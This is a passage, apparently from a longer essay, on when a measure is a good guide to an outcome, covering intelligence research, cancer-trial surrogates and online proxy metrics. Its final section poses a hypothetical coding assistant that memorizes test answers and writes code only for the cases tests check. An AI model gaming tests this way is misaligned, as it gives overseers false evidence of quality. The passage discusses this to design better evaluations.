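*Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span*, a 2020 review, argues that how to interpret such results depends on what general ability is. If it is a real cause of the scores, schooling doesn't seem to raise it. If it only summarizes abilities that influence each other, as mutualism holds, schooling could act only on particular abilities. But if every ability helped every other equally, gains on seven tests should have spread to the remaining three. The Scottish results therefore count somewhat against that simple version of mutualism, though not against one with few or one-way links.

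Training working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time, has had similar results. According to Ritchie and colleagues, recent reviews conclude that it improves performance on working-memory tasks and closely related ones, but apparently not reasoning or arithmetic. They cite a meta-analysis of older adults as a possible exception. Working memory correlates strongly with general ability, so anyone relying on that correlation would have expected training to help much more.

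The best evidence for mutualism comes from following people over time. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (2017) studied 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. People with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and people who reasoned better gained more vocabulary. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same in 227 children aged 6 to 8. Their simulations showed that data of this kind could have favoured the rival models if those had been true.

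However, nobody changed the children's vocabulary. Parents who read to their children a lot may give them a large vocabulary at six and help them reason better at seven. To rule this out, researchers would have to teach vocabulary to a random half of the children and then test everyone's reasoning.

### Comparing the effects of many treatments

A single experiment shows what one way of raising M does to Q. To test more directly whether M is a good guide to Q, researchers can collect many experiments and check whether the treatments that raised M more also raised Q more. Medical statisticians call this relationship trial-level surrogacy, as opposed to patient-level surrogacy, in which patients with a better M tend to have a better outcome.

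*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* gives an example from breast cancer of a measure that predicts patients' outcomes well but treatments' effects on those outcomes poorly. Some patients receive drugs before surgery, and doctors call it a complete response if the surgeon's samples then contain no invasive cancer. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with a complete response relapsed or died at less than half the rate of the others (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But across the trials, a treatment's effect on complete responses explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on relapse and death (95% interval 0 to 25%).

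The result was different for drugs given after surgery for HER2-positive breast cancer, a type with too much of the growth protein HER2. The measure was survival without the cancer returning, and the outcome was overall survival. The two correlated at 0.90 among patients, and across eight trials the effect on the measure explained 85% of the variation in the effect on overall survival, after the analysts excluded one unusual trial. Using the measure could shorten a trial by about half.

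A short calculation shows what the trial-level figure depends on. Suppose treatment j changes M by aⱼ and the outcome by b × aⱼ + cⱼ, where cⱼ is its direct effect. If a and c vary independently across treatments, the share of variation explained is

R² = b² Var(a) / (b² Var(a) + Var(c)).

With b = 0.5, Var(a) = 1 and Var(c) = 0.05, R² is 0.83. It falls to 0.20 if the direct effects vary more, with Var(c) = 1. It also falls, to 0.17, if Var(c) stays at 0.05 but the treatments all change M by similar amounts, with Var(a) = 0.04. A low R² may therefore mean only that the treatments' effects on M were too similar to compare.

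A high R² doesn't prove that M causes the outcome Q either. Suppose treatments change M by raising A or S, and only A affects Q. If every past treatment raised only A, R² would be 1, but the first treatment to raise only S would change M without changing Q.

Doctors' reactions to M can also weaken the relation. Suppose five-year survival is 90% after a complete response and 70% otherwise, and a new drug raises the share of complete responses from 20% to 40%. Survival rises from 74% to 78%. Now suppose doctors give stronger treatment to everyone without a complete response, which raises their survival to 85%. The new drug then raises overall survival only from 86% to 87%, although survival after a complete response is still 90%.

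A relation found in old trials can weaken over time. In ten early trials in advanced colorectal cancer, when patients had few other drugs to turn to, a treatment's effect on time without the cancer growing explained 98% of the variation in its effect on survival. In a later analysis of 22 trials, it explained 46%.

### How much improvement in M is enough?

Even when a treatment's effect on M predicts its effect on the outcome fairly well, there is some risk that it improves M and harms patients. *Surrogacy marker paradox measures in meta-analytic settings* proposes using past trials to estimate that risk for a new treatment, and to find how large the effect on M must be to make harm unlikely. Suppose the effect on the outcome predicted from past trials is half the effect on M, and the prediction error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.4. A treatment that raises M by 1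 then has a predicted benefit of 0.5 and about an 11% chance of doing harm. To bring that chance down to 2.5%, the treatment would have to raise M by about 1.6. The calculation assumes that the new treatment resembles the old ones, and nobody could have checked that for torcetrapib by looking at statins.

*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) gives testable conditions for ruling out the surrogate paradox. Data that fail these conditions could have come from a process that includes the paradox or from a harmless one, so a failed test is a reason to measure the outcome but isn't evidence of harm.

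### Proxy metrics in online experiments

Internet companies can run many more experiments than hospitals. A streaming service might show a new recommendation system to a random half of a group of users and see whether they keep their subscriptions. Most changes affect subscriptions too little to detect without a very large experiment, so companies also track a proxy, such as how much people watch. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) describes a method used at Netflix to estimate how the true effects on the proxy and on the main metric vary together.

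Simply correlating the estimated effects would be misleading, because both estimates come from the same people. If the group with the new system happens to contain more film enthusiasts, it will watch more and cancel less even if the system makes no difference. With n people in each group,

covariance of estimated effects = covariance of true effects + 2Ω/n,

where Ω describes how the two metrics vary and covary among individual users. In Chou's simulations, the metrics have variances of 25 and 16 among users and a covariance of 8. If none of the experiments had any effect, the estimated effects would still correlate at 8/√(25 × 16) = 0.4.

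Chance error can also make a strong relation look weaker than it is. When the true effects in the simulations correlate at 0.8 and each group has 1,000 people, the estimated effects correlate at only about 0.46. To correct for this, Chou estimates Ω from data on individual users and separates its contribution from that of the true effects.

He then combines the two metrics to decide which changes to launch. With the same simulated values, his formula gives the proxy about 93% of the weight when each group has 1,000 people and 11% when each has 20,000. The proxy therefore deserves more weight when the experiment is too small to measure the main metric well. The formula is based on the assumption that new changes come from the same distribution as past ones, so it offers little protection against a change that raises the proxy in an entirely new way.

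Amudala (2026), in *PROXIMA*, shows how easily such a check can go wrong. To imitate 50 experiments, he randomly split the data from one advertising trial into 50 parts. The proxy was whether people visited a site, and the outcome was whether they became customers. The estimated effects on these two measures had the same sign in all 50 parts and correlated at 0.42. But all 50 parts tested the same advertising, so the true effects hardly differed. The correlation mostly reflects that people who visit a site are more likely to buy something. It provides almost no evidence about whether a different advertisement that brought more visits would also bring more customers.

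In his other data set, on video recommendations, the best proxies led to the right decision in 29 of 30 simulated experiments. But 29 of the 30 changes were beneficial, so approving all of them would have done equally well. He also cites more informative evidence from an earlier Netflix study of 200 real experiments. In 95% of cases, predictions from the first 14 days agreed with the results after 63 days. Of the changes that the predictions supported launching, 79% were correct choices.

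### Testing one trained model

Suppose a company trains a coding assistant to pass more automatic tests (M) and wants to know whether this also makes the code it writes easier for people to extend (Q). To measure Q, the company asks programmers to add a feature to code the assistant wrote, without telling them which version wrote it, and records the percentage who succeed within an hour. M and Q have both risen with each new version so far, but newer versions were also larger and trained on better data.

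The most informative experiment is to raise M by several unrelated routes. The company starts from identical copies of the model and trains each until M has risen by 10 percentage points. It repeats every route four times:

| Way of raising M by 10 points | Average change in Q |
|---|---|
| Practice on varied software projects | +6 |
| Lessons in finding and fixing errors | +5 |
| Reward for passing the tests | +2 |
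| Memorizing answers to the tests | 0 |

If Q has a standard deviation of 2 points across repeated runs, the difference between two of these averages has a standard error of 1.4. Chance could easily explain the gap between 6 and 5, but not the gap between 6 and 0. If passing more tests itself made code easier to extend, all four routes should have helped about equally. The results look more like the effect of a shared cause, such as programming skill, which the first two routes improve most.

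Another possibility is that passing tests does help, but memorizing does equal harm. The company can check by having a copy memorize the answers to an unrelated exam. If Q stays the same, memorizing is probably harmless in itself.

To find out whether Q also helps M, the company can randomly assign the assistant tidy or messy half-finished projects to continue. Suppose it passes 58% of the tests when it starts from tidy code and 50% when it starts from messy code. That would mean readable code helps the assistant as well as people, so training it on long projects, where it has to build on its own work, should reward clear code to some extent. If a shared cause were the only link between Q and M, the pass rates should be the same, because the assistant's skill is the same in both groups.

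Next, the company measures Q on kinds of software that the training didn't include. Suppose the gain from varied practice falls only from 6 to 5, but the gain from rewarding passed tests falls from 2 to 0. Varied practice seems to have improved a broad skill, while the reward improved habits that suit only familiar projects, which fits Thomson's idea of overlapping processes. This test would mislead if the new software resembled the training projects more than the company realized, or if the company replaced the programmers with an AI judge that favored long comments.

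The company can also block shortcuts that raise M without improving skill. Suppose it finds that the rewarded copies often guess what a test will check and write code for only that case. It switches to secret tests that change every day and trains new copies for the same length of time. On the original tests, M now rises by 6 points instead of 10, while Q rises by 4 instead of 2. If M caused Q, the smaller gain in M should have brought a smaller gain in Q. If a shared cause raises both, Q should gain as much as before, or more if shortcuts had been taking up training that could have improved skill. Scoring the new copies on the harder secret tests and the old copies on the original ones would make the comparison unfair.

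Finally, the company trains the assistant harder in steps and measures Q at each step. Suppose M ends up 6, 12, 18 and 24 points above its starting level, and Q 4, 7, 7 and 3 points above. The levelling off would fit a shared cause that has reached its limit, or mutual help that has stopped helping. The later fall suggests competition, perhaps because the assistant handles a growing number of rare cases in code that few people can follow. The company should measure the best two copies again with different programmers, since the highest of several noisy results is usually partly luck. If Q had never fallen, the company would know only that any turning point lies beyond a 24-point rise in M.
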